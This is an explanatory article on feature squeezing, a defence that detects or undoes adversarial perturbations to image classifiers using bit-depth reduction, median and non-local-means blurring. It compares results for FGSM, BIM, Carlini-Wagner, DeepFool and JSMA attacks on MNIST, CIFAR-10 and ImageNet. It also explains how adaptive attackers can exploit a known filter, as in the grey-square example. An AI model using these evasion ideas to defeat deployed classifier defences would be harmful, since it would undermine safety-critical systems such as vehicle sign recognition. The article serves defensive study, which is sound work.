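# Feature squeezing: protecting image classifiers with bit-depth reduction, blurring and majority voting

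## Adversarial images and the idea of filtering the input

Feature squeezing protects image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "stop sign" to a picture, from pictures altered to make them give a wrong label. The defender makes simplified copies of each incoming picture, with fewer colour levels or a slight blur, and runs the original and the copies through the same classifier. If the answers disagree strongly, someone has probably tampered with the picture. Xu, Evans and Qi, of the University of Virginia, introduced the method in *Feature Squeezing*, first posted in April 2017 and presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2018. They compare the prediction on the original with the prediction on each copy and use the largest difference to detect tampering. Their paper does not use majority voting over the copies, a separate rule that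 returns a label instead of an alarm.

### From pixels to a wrong label

An image reaches the classifier as a list of numbers, one per pixel if the image is grey and three per pixel (red, green, blue) if it is in colour. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the classifiers discussed here use the same values rescaled to between 0 and 1. The classifier is a deep neural network, a stack of layers that transform the numbers in turn. The last layer produces the prediction vector, which contains one probability for each possible class. These probabilities add up to 1. For example, if a classifier of handwritten digits, which has ten classes, gives 0.97 to "1" and spreads the rest over the other nine digits, the label is "1" and the confidence is 97%.

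An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The difference between the altered input and the original is called the perturbation. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case, a photograph of a panda that a network labels correctly until a faint pattern is laid over it, and then labels "gibbon" with high confidence. In their conference slides, Xu, Evans and Qi (2018) showed a handwritten 1 that their classifier recognised with 100% confidence, next to three altered versions that it labelled "4" or "2" with confidence between 83.8% and 100%.

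Written out, with *x* for the original, *x′* for the altered image and *g* for the label the classifier gives, an untargeted attack succeeds if

g(x′) ≠ g(x) and Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε.

A targeted attack must make the classifier output a particular wrong label *t*, so that g(x′) = t. Δ measures the distance between the original and altered images, and ε is the largest distance the attacker is allowed. Together they approximate whether a person would still see the same thing in the picture, which is harder to define. Researchers mostly use three distances, which behave quite differently on, for example, a grey image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels.

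- An L0 attack limits how many pixels change, and puts no limit on how much. An attacker with a budget of 4 may turn four black pixels fully white.
- An L∞ attack limits the largest change to any pixel. With a budget of 0.1 the attacker may shift all 784 pixels, each by up to a tenth of the full range.
- An L2 attack limits the Euclidean size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A budget of 1 pays for one pixel changed by 1, or for 100 pixels changed by 0.1 each, since √(100 × 0.1²) = 1.

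In Xu and colleagues' experiments on photographs, one L∞ attack changed 99.4% of the pixels by at most about 0.008, or two steps on the scale from 0 to 255. One L0 attack changed 0.3% of the pixels, by as much as 0.9. The L∞ attack leaves a haze too faint to notice, while the L0 attack leaves scattered bright or dark specks. A filter that removes the haze may well leave the specks in place.

### Filtering, detecting and rectifying

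The simplest way to use a filter as a defence is to apply it to every input and accept whatever label the classifier then gives. Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, class such defences as model-agnostic because they try to remove the perturbation from the image and leave the classifier unchanged. The filter also distorts unaltered images, so it can lower clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the classifier labels correctly.

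Detection means deciding whether an input is adversarial, so that the system can reject it. The system keeps the original label unless the detector flags the input. A detector is judged by its detection rate, the share of successful adversarial examples it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of unaltered images it flags by mistake. Xu and colleagues give cases in which detection is enough. An autonomous drone can fly back to its base, and the operator of an online classifier can identify and block a client who keeps sending suspicious inputs, perhaps before any attempt has worked.

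Discarding altered images is not enough to keep a self-driving car safe. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, consider a stop sign that an attacker has altered. If the car detects the tampering and discards the image, it does not stop. If it brakes at every alarm, it will also brake where it should not, for instance when the altered sign was a speed limit. The car needs the label that the sign had before the attack. Recovering that label is called rectification, and Morimoto and colleagues do it by attacking the altered image a second time, after a detector has flagged it. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks*, mention demonstrations from 2021 and 2022 in which a small sticker made an autonomous vehicle mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, though they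 knew of no real accident caused this way.

Filtering and rectification are easy to confuse because both end in a label, and the literature does not always distinguish them. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) contrasts only "complete defense", which restores acceptable accuracy on adversarial examples, with "detection only". *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?* (2020) classes total variance minimisation as rectification, although Guo and colleagues had presented it as an input transformation. In practice, the two differ in which images they process. A rectifier behind a detector handles only flagged images and can alter them heavily, while a filter on every input must be mild enough not to spoil the unaltered images, which are the majority.

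Squeezed copies can be used for any of these purposes, but success at one does not imply success at another. A detector only has to detect whether two predictions differ, without determining which of them, if either, is right.

### Less room for the attacker

Feature squeezing is based on the idea that the input space, the set of all images a classifier could receive, is far larger than the task requires. There are 256^784 possible grey images with 784 pixels and 256 values per pixel. People read handwritten digits perfectly well in pure black and white, which reduces the number to 2^784. Xu and colleagues argue that the unnecessary extra space gives attackers room to create adversarial examples. A squeezer is a fixed filter that removes detail, so many different images become the same squeezed copy. If an original and its adversarial version become the same copy, the classifier must give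 them the same label, and the perturbation has no effect. The copies do not need to be identical for the defence to work, but the squeezer must undo the effect of the perturbation on adversarial examples while hardly changing the predictions on unaltered images.

This is an intuition, not a proof. On a 2017 poster, Xu and colleagues called irrelevant features the root cause of adversarial examples. In the paper they claim less, and concede that there is still no theory of them. A space of 2^784 images is also still enormous, and its size alone does not show how many of the remaining images would be mislabeled. The case for squeezing therefore has to come from experiments.

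Most defences of the time changed the classifier rather than its input. In adversarial training, the developer adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. This at least doubles the computation needed for training and, according to Xu and colleagues, works best if the developer has guessed the attacker's method. Gradient masking hides the attacker's main tool, the gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the classifier's error grows as each pixel changes. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported that their version shrank the gradients by a factor of 10^30. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated it within a year. Hiding the gradient also helps little if an attacker can build adversarial examples on a different network, because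 these often fool the protected classifier too.

Other groups trained a second network to recognise adversarial examples. This requires many such examples, and the detector tends to overfit to the attacks it was trained on. The closest relative of feature squeezing was MagNet, which Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen published in 2017. It relies on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), one part of MagNet detects inputs that lie far from normal data, and the autoencoder moves the less extreme ones back towards it. MagNet also compares predictions on original and filtered images, and another group had independently suggested using black-and-white and median filters to remove perturbations, so neither idea was unique to Xu and colleagues. Their contribution was to combine the comparison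 with ready-made filters that need no training. Squeezing leaves the classifier unchanged, so a defender can add it to a model that has already gone through adversarial training.

### The 2018 test bed

Xu and colleagues tested the method on three standard collections of images, with one existing classifier for each.

| Dataset | Images | Classifier | Clean accuracy (top-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 handwritten digits, grey, 28 × 28 pixels, 10 classes | seven-layer convolutional network | 99.43% |
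| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 small colour pictures, 32 × 32 pixels, 10 classes | DenseNet | 94.84% |
| ImageNet | about 1.25 million colour photographs, resized to 224 × 224 pixels, 1,000 classes | MobileNet | 68.36% |

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's most probable class is the right one. The ImageNet figure is low partly because the authors chose a small network, of a kind common on phones, to keep the experiments manageable. The right class is among that network's five most probable in 88.25% of cases, against 93.03% for a larger network of the period. The paper's table of filter results lists the same unfiltered model at 69.70% instead, so differences of a point or so on ImageNet deserve little weight.

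The attacks come from seven algorithms. The fast gradient sign method is the simplest, and its formula fits on a line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(g(x), y)).

J is the loss, which measures how far the prediction is from the correct label *y*, and ∇ₓJ is its gradient. With ε = 0.1, a pixel of value 0.4 becomes 0.5 if brightening it raises the loss, and 0.3 if darkening it does.

| Attack | Limit | Method | Success on CIFAR-10 |
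|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (fast gradient sign method) | L∞ | one step of equal size for every pixel, in the direction that raises the loss | 85% |
| BIM (basic iterative method) | L∞ | many small FGSM steps that stay within the budget | 92% |
| CW∞ (Carlini and Wagner) | L∞ | lowers the ceiling on pixel changes until no solution remains | 100%, 100% |
| DeepFool | L2 | treats the borders between classes as flat and steps across the nearest | 98% |
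| CW2 | L2 | searches for the smallest change that produces the target label | 100%, 100% |
| CW0 | L0 | runs CW2 repeatedly and freezes the pixels that matter least | 100%, 100% |
| JSMA (Jacobian saliency map approach) | L0 | keeps altering the pixels that most favour the target label | 100%, 98% |

FGSM, BIM and DeepFool are untargeted. The authors ran each of the other four attacks twice, once targeting the next class in the list and once targeting the class that the classifier rated least likely, for eleven attacks in all. The table lists the two percentages in that order.

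The samples were small because some attacks are slow. FGSM takes 0.02 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, while CW0 takes more than six minutes there and up to a quarter of an hour on ImageNet. For each dataset, the authors used as seeds the first 100 test images that the classifier labelled correctly. They left out DeepFool on MNIST because people could not recognise the resulting images, and JSMA on ImageNet because their machine ran out of memory. With 100 images, a measured rate of 85% has a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points either way. Pooling the attacks narrows that margin less than the total number of adversarial images suggests, because every attack on a dataset starts from the same 100 images.

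Most of these tests assume a static attacker, who knows the classifier completely, including its weights, but does not know that a defence is in use. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack against it. The usual terms "white-box" and "black-box" describe access to the classifier instead. A white-box attacker can inspect it, as the static attacker in the 2018 tests can, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs.

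Xu and colleagues give an example of how knowing the defence helps an attacker. Suppose the defender relies on a single filter that rounds every pixel to black or white. An attacker who knows this can compose an image from the values 0.49 and 0.51 that looks like a plain grey square to a person but, after rounding, becomes any black-and-white picture the attacker likes. Comparing the predictions before and after the filter would expose this trick, but an attacker can take the comparison into account too. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) soon presented an attack that did.

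The gap between the two kinds of attacker persists with newer filters and attacks. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests strong JPEG compression, at quality 20 out of 100, as a filter that needs little computation. Accuracy under attack was 70.6% when the perturbations were built to survive only qualities from 60 to 95. It fell to 58.5% when the researchers added an attack built for qualities as low as 10, a range that included the defender's setting.

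## Bit-depth reduction

Bit-depth reduction rounds every pixel to one of a few evenly spaced values, regardless of the pixels around it. The bit depth is the number of binary digits used to store each value. 8 bits allow 2^8 = 256 values, 4 bits allow 16, and a single bit allows two, which are black and white in a greyscale image. In a colour image the filter rounds red, green and blue separately, so a 4-bit copy can contain 16³ = 4,096 colours instead of about 16.8 million. Xu and colleagues saw almost no difference between the original colour images and copies with 4 bits per channel, but they saw losses with fewer bits.

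### The rounding rule

To reduce a pixel value *x* between 0 and 1 to *i* bits, the filter multiplies it by 2^i − 1, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by 2^i − 1 again:

Q(x) = round((2^i − 1) · x) / (2^i − 1).

The factor is 2^i − 1 because zero is one of the levels, so sixteen levels from 0 to 1 have fifteen gaps between them. The result is still between 0 and 1, so the classifier can use it without rescaling. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, write the same rule for any number of levels *k*, with k − 1 as the factor. The conference slides of Xu and colleagues give a factor of 2 for the 1-bit filter, but that would produce three levels (0, 0.5 and 1), so the formula in their paper is the correct one.

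On a scale from 0 to 255, 4 bits give 16 levels spaced 255/15 = 17 apart (0, 17, 34 and so on). Rounding switches from one level to the next at the midpoint between them, which is 127.5 for the levels 119 and 136.

If an attacker darkens a pixel from 140 to 136, 4-bit reduction removes the change. The original value gives 140/255 × 15 = 8.24, which rounds to 8, and level 8 is output as 8 × 17 = 136. The altered value gives exactly 8, so its output is also 136. If the attacker darkens a pixel from 130 to 126, the reduction enlarges the change from 4 to 17. The original value gives 7.65, which rounds to 8, for an output of 136. The altered value gives 7.41, which rounds to 7, for an output of 119.

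### Why rounding does not shrink the perturbation

How often each outcome occurs depends on where the pixels lie between the levels. For example, the seventeen values from 128 to 144 all round to 136. If each is lowered by 4, the thirteen values that started from 132 to 144 still round to 136, but the four that started from 128 to 131 now round to 119. The changes total 17 × 4 = 68 before rounding and 4 × 17 = 68 after it. So if an image's pixel values are spread evenly between the levels, rounding doesn't alter the average change per pixel.

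The same holds for any gap *D* between levels. A change of size *δ* smaller than *D* crosses a cutoff in a fraction δ/D of the pixels and becomes *D* in each of them, so the average change per pixel is still (δ/D) × D = δ.

The L2 size grows because squaring gives more weight to a few large changes than to many small ones. In the example, the squared changes add up to 17 × 4² = 272 before rounding and 4 × 17² = 1,156 afterwards, so the L2 size roughly doubles (√(1,156/272) ≈ 2.06). In general, it grows by a factor of √(D/δ), which is largest for the faintest perturbations. For a change of one step out of 255, the factor is √17, or about 4.1. The largest change to any pixel also rises, from 4 to 17. Only the number of altered pixels falls, from all of them to just under a quarter.

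Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, found a similar amplification inside a network. They rounded the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, to 3 bits after the first layer and compared 128 CIFAR-10 images with attacked versions of them. Rounding brought the two sets of activations closer together when the attack was weak, but drove them further apart when the attacker could change pixels by more than 3 steps out of 255. Lin and colleagues assume that perturbations of the input image are small enough for rounding to remove them, but they measured activations. For evenly spread pixel values, no perturbation is that small, since √(D/δ) is above 1 for every change smaller than the gap. Activations probably behave differently because many of them are exactly zero, so a small change leaves them far from any cutoff.

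If rounding helps on photographs, it does so by breaking up the pattern of the perturbation, whose changes the attacker has chosen to work together. Rounding to 4 bits removes about three quarters of the changes in a perturbation of size 4 and makes the rest four times as large. Which changes remain depends on where each pixel's original value lay between two levels, which has little to do with how much the change contributes to the attack. In a smooth area such as a clear sky, where neighbouring pixels have almost the same value, rounding may remove or enlarge a whole patch of the perturbation at once.

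Breaking the pattern can matter more than the size of the change, because classifiers tolerate random noise far better than adversarial perturbations. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that when the borders between classes are not too curved, random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label, where *d* is the number of values in the image. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already derived the same factor for linear classifiers, which use a weighted sum of the pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the factor is about 55.

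If pixel values are spread evenly, 4-bit rounding moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of about 1.07. In the 2018 measurements, the CW2 attack fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier with perturbations averaging 0.29 to 0.36, about a third of that distance. Yet rounding unaltered images lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than two percentage points.

After rounding, however, every pixel whose value changes still moves in the direction the attacker chose, so the perturbation is not random noise. In a linear classifier, the push towards the wrong class would on average be as strong after rounding as before, because rounding preserves the average change. Fawzi and colleagues also show that the protection fades quickly when noise is only partly random. An attacker who can choose freely within a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times the smallest adversarial one. Deep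 networks are not linear, so this reasoning does not establish how much of the push survives in them.

### Digits that are already black and white

The handwritten digits of MNIST are different because most of their pixels are black or nearly white, far from the 1-bit filter's single cutoff at 0.5. Xu and colleagues point out that a change of 0.3 in either direction has no effect on any pixel that started below 0.2 or above 0.8. Raising a pixel from 0.10 to 0.40 is a large change, but the filter still returns 0, and a pixel lowered from 0.85 to 0.55 still becomes 1. The filter therefore erases most of the perturbation on MNIST.

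Chen and colleagues found that in the median MNIST image, an attacker could push only about 47 of the 784 pixels to the other level. These are grey pixels, like those along the edges of pen strokes.

They found no such structure in CIFAR-10, whose training images contain about 4 million distinct colours that do not form separate clusters. Using a few widely spaced levels makes it hard for an attacker to move a pixel from one level to another, but it also merges colours that the classifier needs to tell apart. The classifier keeps its accuracy when there are many closely spaced levels, but some pixels in every image then lie next to a cutoff. Chen and colleagues illustrate the merging problem with one-pixel images, where one class has values near 0.6 and the other near 1. A 1-bit filter turns both into 1, so no classifier can separate them. In their CIFAR-10 tests, accuracy on unaltered images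 fell from 95.01% to 83.66% at 3 bits and 38.30% at 1 bit.

### Accuracy on attacked images

Xu and colleagues tested the 1-bit filter on MNIST and the 4-bit and 5-bit filters on the two colour datasets. They ran the attacks against the unfiltered classifier, applied the filter to the resulting images and counted how many the classifier then labelled correctly. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the next-class target and the second is for the least likely class. All figures are percentages.

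| Attack | MNIST, no filter | MNIST, 1-bit | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, 5-bit | CIFAR-10, 4-bit | ImageNet, no filter | ImageNet, 5-bit | ImageNet, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (L∞) | 54 | 92 | 15 | 17 | 21 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| BIM (L∞) | 9 | 87 | 8 | 13 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| CW∞ (L∞) | 0, 0 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 12, 19 | 69, 74 | 0, 0 | 33, 60 | 66, 79 |
| DeepFool (L2) | – | – | 2 | 40 | 72 | 11 | 21 | 44 |
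| CW2 (L2) | 0, 0 | 83, 66 | 0, 0 | 40, 47 | 84, 84 | 10, 3 | 68, 66 | 84, 82 |
| CW0 (L0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 7, 10 | 0, 0 | 7, 18 | 38, 67 |
| JSMA (L0) | 27, 40 | 50, 49 | 0, 0 | 21, 17 | 23, 20 | – | – | – |
| All attacks | 13.00 | 62.70 | 2.27 | 20.55 | 44.82 | 2.78 | 30.56 | 52.11 |
| Unaltered images | 99.43 | 99.33 | 94.84 | 94.55 | 93.11 | 69.70 | 69.40 | 68.00 |

The attacked images were all made from originals that the classifier had labelled correctly, which is why the 4-bit filter can reach 84% accuracy against CW2 on ImageNet when clean accuracy is only 68%. The columns without a filter include failed attacks. For example, the classifier still labelled 54 of the 100 MNIST images correctly after FGSM without a filter, so the filter raised accuracy from 54% to 92%.

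On MNIST, the 1-bit filter recovered every image that CW∞ had altered and lowered clean accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. The attack's largest change to any pixel averaged 0.25 to 0.28, too little to move a black or white pixel across the cutoff. CW2 limits the total size of the change, so it can change a single pixel more. When it targeted the next class, its largest change averaged 0.66 and the filter recovered 83% of the images. When it targeted the least likely class, its largest change averaged 0.73 and the filter recovered 66%.

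Coarser rounding defended the colour images better. Going from 5 bits to 4 on CIFAR-10 more than doubled accuracy on attacked images, from 20.55% to 44.82%, and lowered clean accuracy from 94.55% to 93.11%. On ImageNet, the same step raised accuracy on attacked images from 30.56% to 52.11% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points. The 4-bit filter recovered more than 80% of the images attacked with CW2 on both datasets. Xu and colleagues still judged the results too weak for a stand-alone defence, even against attackers who do not know about the filter. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in DINOv2, a much newer vision model. Rounding each channel to three levels restored accuracy under one attack from 0% to 80.08% but lowered clean accuracy from 94.89% to 85.85%.

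FGSM and BIM got past the filters most easily on colour images. Xu and colleagues suspect that their squeezers do badly against these two attacks because the attacks change images more than newer ones do. This explanation is plausible for FGSM but does not fit BIM. On CIFAR-10, BIM's perturbations were smaller than those of CW∞ in both L∞ and L2 norm, yet the 4-bit filter recovered 29% of the BIM images, against 69% and 74% for CW∞.

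On ImageNet, BIM changed nearly every pixel by about 0.004, or one step out of 255. Rounding to 4 bits leaves levels 17 steps apart, so it should erase such a change in about 16 of every 17 pixels. Yet the classifier still mislabelled 96 of the 100 images after rounding. The few pixels that jumped to a different level may have been enough to cause these errors because they all changed in the direction the attack chose.

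How the attacks search may also matter. BIM keeps raising the classifier's error for as long as its budget allows, while the Carlini and Wagner attacks look for the smallest change that works. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017), a short note on a blurring filter, argues that keeping the change so small is partly why those attacks are so easy to undo. Neither idea explains every row of the table, and the 2018 paper leaves the question to future research.

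### Why L0 attacks survive

An L0 attack makes a few very large changes, which rounding cannot reverse. On MNIST, CW0 altered about 37 to 47 pixels per image (5% to 6%), and its largest changes covered almost the full range from black to white. When the attack raises a black pixel to 0.996, the 1-bit filter rounds it up to 1, making it slightly brighter. Accuracy on these images stayed at 0%. On CIFAR-10, the largest CW0 changes averaged 0.65 to 0.71, or about ten levels at 4 bits, and the filter recovered at most 10% of the images.

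The ImageNet figures do not follow this pattern. The 4-bit filter recovered 38% and 67% of the CW0 images, although the attack had altered some pixels by about 0.9 and rounding does not remove changes that large. The recovery must therefore come from the small errors that rounding adds to the rest of the picture, or from slight shifts in the altered pixels themselves. Either would mean that the attack was easier to disrupt than its large pixel changes suggest. A filter that compares each pixel with its neighbours can remove these changes directly, and in the 2018 tests blurring did far better than rounding against L0 attacks.

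### Why the authors do not use the filter alone

An attacker who knows the filter can also exploit this amplification. Xu and colleagues cite the grey square with pixels at 0.49 and 0.51 as their reason for not proposing a single squeezer as a defence. The 1-bit filter turns a difference of 0.02 between two pixels into a difference of 1, fifty times as large. At MNIST size, the square's L2 distance from a uniform grey is only 0.01 × √784 = 0.28, about a tenth of what CW2 needed to change a real digit's label. In their 2017 note, they warned against relying on the squeezed copy alone, whatever the squeezer.

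Xu and colleagues also combined the 1-bit filter with adversarial training and tested the combination on all 10,000 MNIST test images. They trained one classifier on FGSM examples and another on examples made by PGD (projected gradient descent), which is BIM from a random starting point. Both types of examples had a budget of 0.3.

Against FGSM, an ordinary classifier with the filter was more accurate than one adversarially trained with FGSM at every budget from 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.3, the filtered classifier reached 93.03% and the adversarially trained one 92.38%, even though the latter had been trained on that exact attack. Adversarial training with PGD beat the filter at budgets of 0.2 and 0.3, but slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered digits.

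At a budget of 0.4, larger than any used in its training, the PGD-trained classifier's accuracy fell to 14.84%. The ordinary classifier with the filter in front of it kept 87.60% accuracy, and combining the filter with PGD training gave 94.21%. The filter can still work at 0.4 because the attacker cannot push a pixel that started below 0.1 or above 0.9 across the cutoff. This protection ends at 0.5, where the attacker can bring even a pure black pixel to the cutoff.

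The filter itself costs almost nothing to run. But all these figures, including the 94.21%, are for a static attacker.

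## Blurring: median, Gaussian and non-local filters

Rounding treats each pixel separately, so it cannot distinguish a speck added by an attacker from a bright pixel that belongs in the picture. Blurring, also called spatial smoothing, computes each new pixel value from several pixels, so it can weaken or remove one that does not match its surroundings. Xu and colleagues tested two blurring filters in 2018, the median filter and non-local means. Many later experiments use Gaussian blur, a weighted average of neighbouring pixels.

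### The median filter

A median filter slides a small square window over the image. At each position, it sorts the values inside the window and sets the centre pixel to the middle value. The image keeps its size, but neighbouring pixels become more alike. A one-pixel window changes nothing, and a window as large as the image would make almost the whole picture a single colour.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a software library of attacks and defences, defines the position of the window. For a window of width *w*, the rows around row *i* run from i − ⌊w/2⌋ to i + ⌈w/2⌉ − 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The columns follow the same rule. With w = 3, the window extends one pixel in every direction from the pixel being replaced. With w = 2, it covers rows i − 1 and i, so that pixel is at the lower right. The library filters red, green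 and blue separately in colour images.

Xu and colleagues place the 2×2 window in the same way. Its four values have two middle ones, and the filter returns the larger. Xu and colleagues call this choice arbitrary, but it makes the filter treat bright and dark pixels differently. Two adjacent bright pixels in a dark area remain, while two adjacent dark pixels in a bright area disappear. For example, if the window holds 20, 20, 250 and 250, the filter returns 250. A white line one pixel wide on a black background becomes two pixels wide. A 3×3 median deletes the same line because it fills only three of the nine places in the window.

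At the border, part of the filter's window falls outside the image. Xu and colleagues fill that part by reflecting the image at its edge. Their median filter, from the SciPy software library, extends a row a b c d to d c b a | a b c d | d c b a, so the outermost pixel appears twice. As a result, the 2×2 filter doesn't remove a single bright speck in the top row or the left column, because the speck fills at least two of the four places in its window.

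### One altered pixel under three filters

A 3×3 patch of an image might have grey values of 100, 102, 104 in the top row, 101, 101, 103 in the middle row and 99, 100, 102 in the bottom row, on a scale from 0 to 255. An attacker raises the centre pixel from 101 to 255.

- The median filter sorts the values into 99, 100, 100, 101, 102, 102, 103, 104 and 255 and returns the fifth, 102. On the unaltered patch it would have returned 101.
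- The mean filter adds up the nine values and divides by nine, which gives 1,066/9 = 118.4. On the unaltered patch it would have returned 101.3.
- A Gaussian filter gives less weight to pixels further from the centre. A common 3×3 version uses 4/16 for the centre, 2/16 for each of the four pixels beside it and 1/16 for each corner. It returns 139.8 instead of 101.3.

The median would also be 102 if the attacker had chosen 150 instead of 255, since only the order of the values matters. The mean and Gaussian averages depend on the size of the change and spread it to neighbouring pixels. The mean filter adds 154/9 = 17.1 to each of the nine pixels whose windows contain the speck. The Gaussian filter adds 38.5 at the centre, 19.3 to each pixel beside it and 9.6 to each pixel at the corners. For both filters, the additions total 154, the same amount the attacker added.

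Averaging spreads a change over more pixels, whereas rounding concentrates it in fewer. The mean filter reduces this speck's L2 size to a third of its original value, and the Gaussian reduces it to three eighths.

### Non-local means

Averaging removes random noise well if the averaged pixels have the same true colour. Buades, Coll and Morel (2011), in *Non-Local Means Denoising*, note that averaging nine such pixels divides the noise by three. Neighbouring pixels often differ in true colour, for instance at an edge, where half of them belong to a different object. Non-local means therefore searches a larger area for matching pixels, using the similarity of the small patches around two pixels to determine whether they match.

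For each pixel *p*, the filter goes through every pixel *q* in a search window, measures how much the two patches differ, and computes

new value of p = Σ w(p, q) · u(q) / Σ w(p, q), with w(p, q) = exp(−d²/h²).

Here u(q) is the value of pixel *q*, d² is the average squared difference between the two patches, and *h* is the filter strength. This is the simplest form of the weight. Buades and colleagues first subtract an allowance for noise from d², so patches that differ only by noise get full weight.

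Xu and colleagues write the filter's settings as three numbers, so "11-3-4" means a search window of 11×11 pixels, patches of 3×3 pixels and a strength of 4. With these settings, the filter compares up to 121 patches for each pixel. If two patches differ by 4 grey levels at every pixel, the weight is exp(−1) = 0.37, and if they differ by 8 levels, it is 0.02. A higher strength removes more noise but also more detail. The tutorial for the software they used, OpenCV's *Image Denoising*, recommends a search window of 21 and a patch size of 7, and describes a strength of 10 as acceptable, so 11-3-4 is a mild setting. For colour images, the software separates lightness from colour and filters each on its own.

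The weights also explain why this filter leaves isolated specks in place. A pixel raised by 154 makes its 3×3 patch differ from a clean one by d² = 154²/9 ≈ 2,635. At strength 4 the weight is exp(−165), which is practically zero. The patch matches only itself, so the speck keeps its value. Buades and colleagues prevent this by capping the weight of a pixel's own patch at the largest weight among the others. The weak results against L0 attacks in 2018 suggest that the version Xu and colleagues used lacked this cap.

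### Accuracy in the 2018 tests

Xu and colleagues tested the blurring filters on the same attacked images as the rounding filters. They did not test non-local means on MNIST because digits contain few patches similar enough to average. All figures are percentages of attacked images that the classifier labelled correctly after filtering. As before, the first number in each pair is for the next-class target and the second is for the least likely target.

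| Attack | MNIST, 2×2 median | MNIST, 3×3 median | CIFAR-10, 2×2 median | CIFAR-10, non-local | ImageNet, 2×2 median | ImageNet, 3×3 median | ImageNet, non-local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (L∞) | 61 | 59 | 38 | 27 | 22 | 33 | 10 |
| BIM (L∞) | 16 | 14 | 56 | 46 | 28 | 41 | 25 |
| CW∞ (L∞) | 70, 55 | 43, 46 | 84, 86 | 80, 84 | 75, 81 | 73, 76 | 77, 82 |
| DeepFool (L2) | – | – | 83 | 76 | 72 | 66 | 57 |
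| CW2 (L2) | 51, 35 | 51, 53 | 87, 83 | 84, 88 | 81, 84 | 77, 79 | 87, 86 |
| CW0 (L0) | 39, 36 | 67, 59 | 88, 85 | 11, 11 | 85, 85 | 81, 79 | 43, 47 |
| JSMA (L0) | 62, 56 | 82, 79 | 84, 76 | 44, 32 | – | – | – |

The next table sets the accuracy recovered over all attacks against the clean accuracy that each filter costs.

| Dataset | Filter | Attacked images (%) | Unaltered images (%) | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
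|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 13.00 | 99.43 | – |
| MNIST | 2×2 median | 48.10 | 99.28 | 0.15 |
| MNIST | 3×3 median | 55.30 | 98.95 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 2.27 | 94.84 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 2×2 median | 77.27 | 89.29 | 5.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | non-local means (11-3-4) | 53.00 | 91.18 | 3.66 |
| ImageNet | none | 2.78 | 69.70 | – |
| ImageNet | 2×2 median | 68.11 | 65.40 | 4.30 |
| ImageNet | 3×3 median | 67.22 | 62.10 | 7.60 |
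| ImageNet | non-local means (11-3-4) | 57.11 | 65.40 | 4.30 |

On the colour images, the 2×2 median recovered more accuracy under attack than any other filter or 4-bit rounding, but on CIFAR-10 it also reduced accuracy on unaltered images the most. Non-local means reduced it less there, and its main weakness was that it failed against L0 attacks. On ImageNet, non-local means reduced clean accuracy by exactly as much as the 2×2 median and recovered 11 points less.

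Filtering every CIFAR-10 image with the 2×2 median would raise accuracy by 75 points on attacked images and lower it by 5.55 points on the others. It would reduce total errors only if more than about 7% of incoming images were adversarial, and few systems are attacked that often. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 6% for the 2×2 median on ImageNet, but less than half a percent on MNIST, where the filter barely lowers accuracy on clean images.

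The recovered percentages also depend on the strength of the attack. In their 2017 note, Xu and colleagues tested the 2×2 median on 1,000 MNIST digits, using attacks close to their default settings. For next-class targets, it recovered 87.9% of the CW2 images, 93.6% of the CW∞ images and 75.8% of the CW0 images. The corresponding 2018 figures are 51%, 70% and 39%. For the later tests, the team tuned the attacks so that the classifier gave the wrong label with high confidence, which probably explains most of the drop.

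### Why the median suits L0 attacks

The median filter removes an altered pixel if most pixels in its window are unaltered and have similar values. This is usually the case in L0 attacks because they are limited to changing a few pixels. As *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out, that limit also forces the attacker to change each of those pixels strongly. The result resembles salt-and-pepper noise, scattered white and black dots that engineers commonly remove with a median filter. On CIFAR-10, the 2×2 median filter raised accuracy on the four L0 attacks from 0% to between 76% and 88%.

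The filter itself causes part of the remaining gap. It lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.84% to 89.29%, so at least about 6% of the images that were correctly labelled without it become errors. Even if it removed every trace of an attack, it would therefore recover only about 94% of the images.

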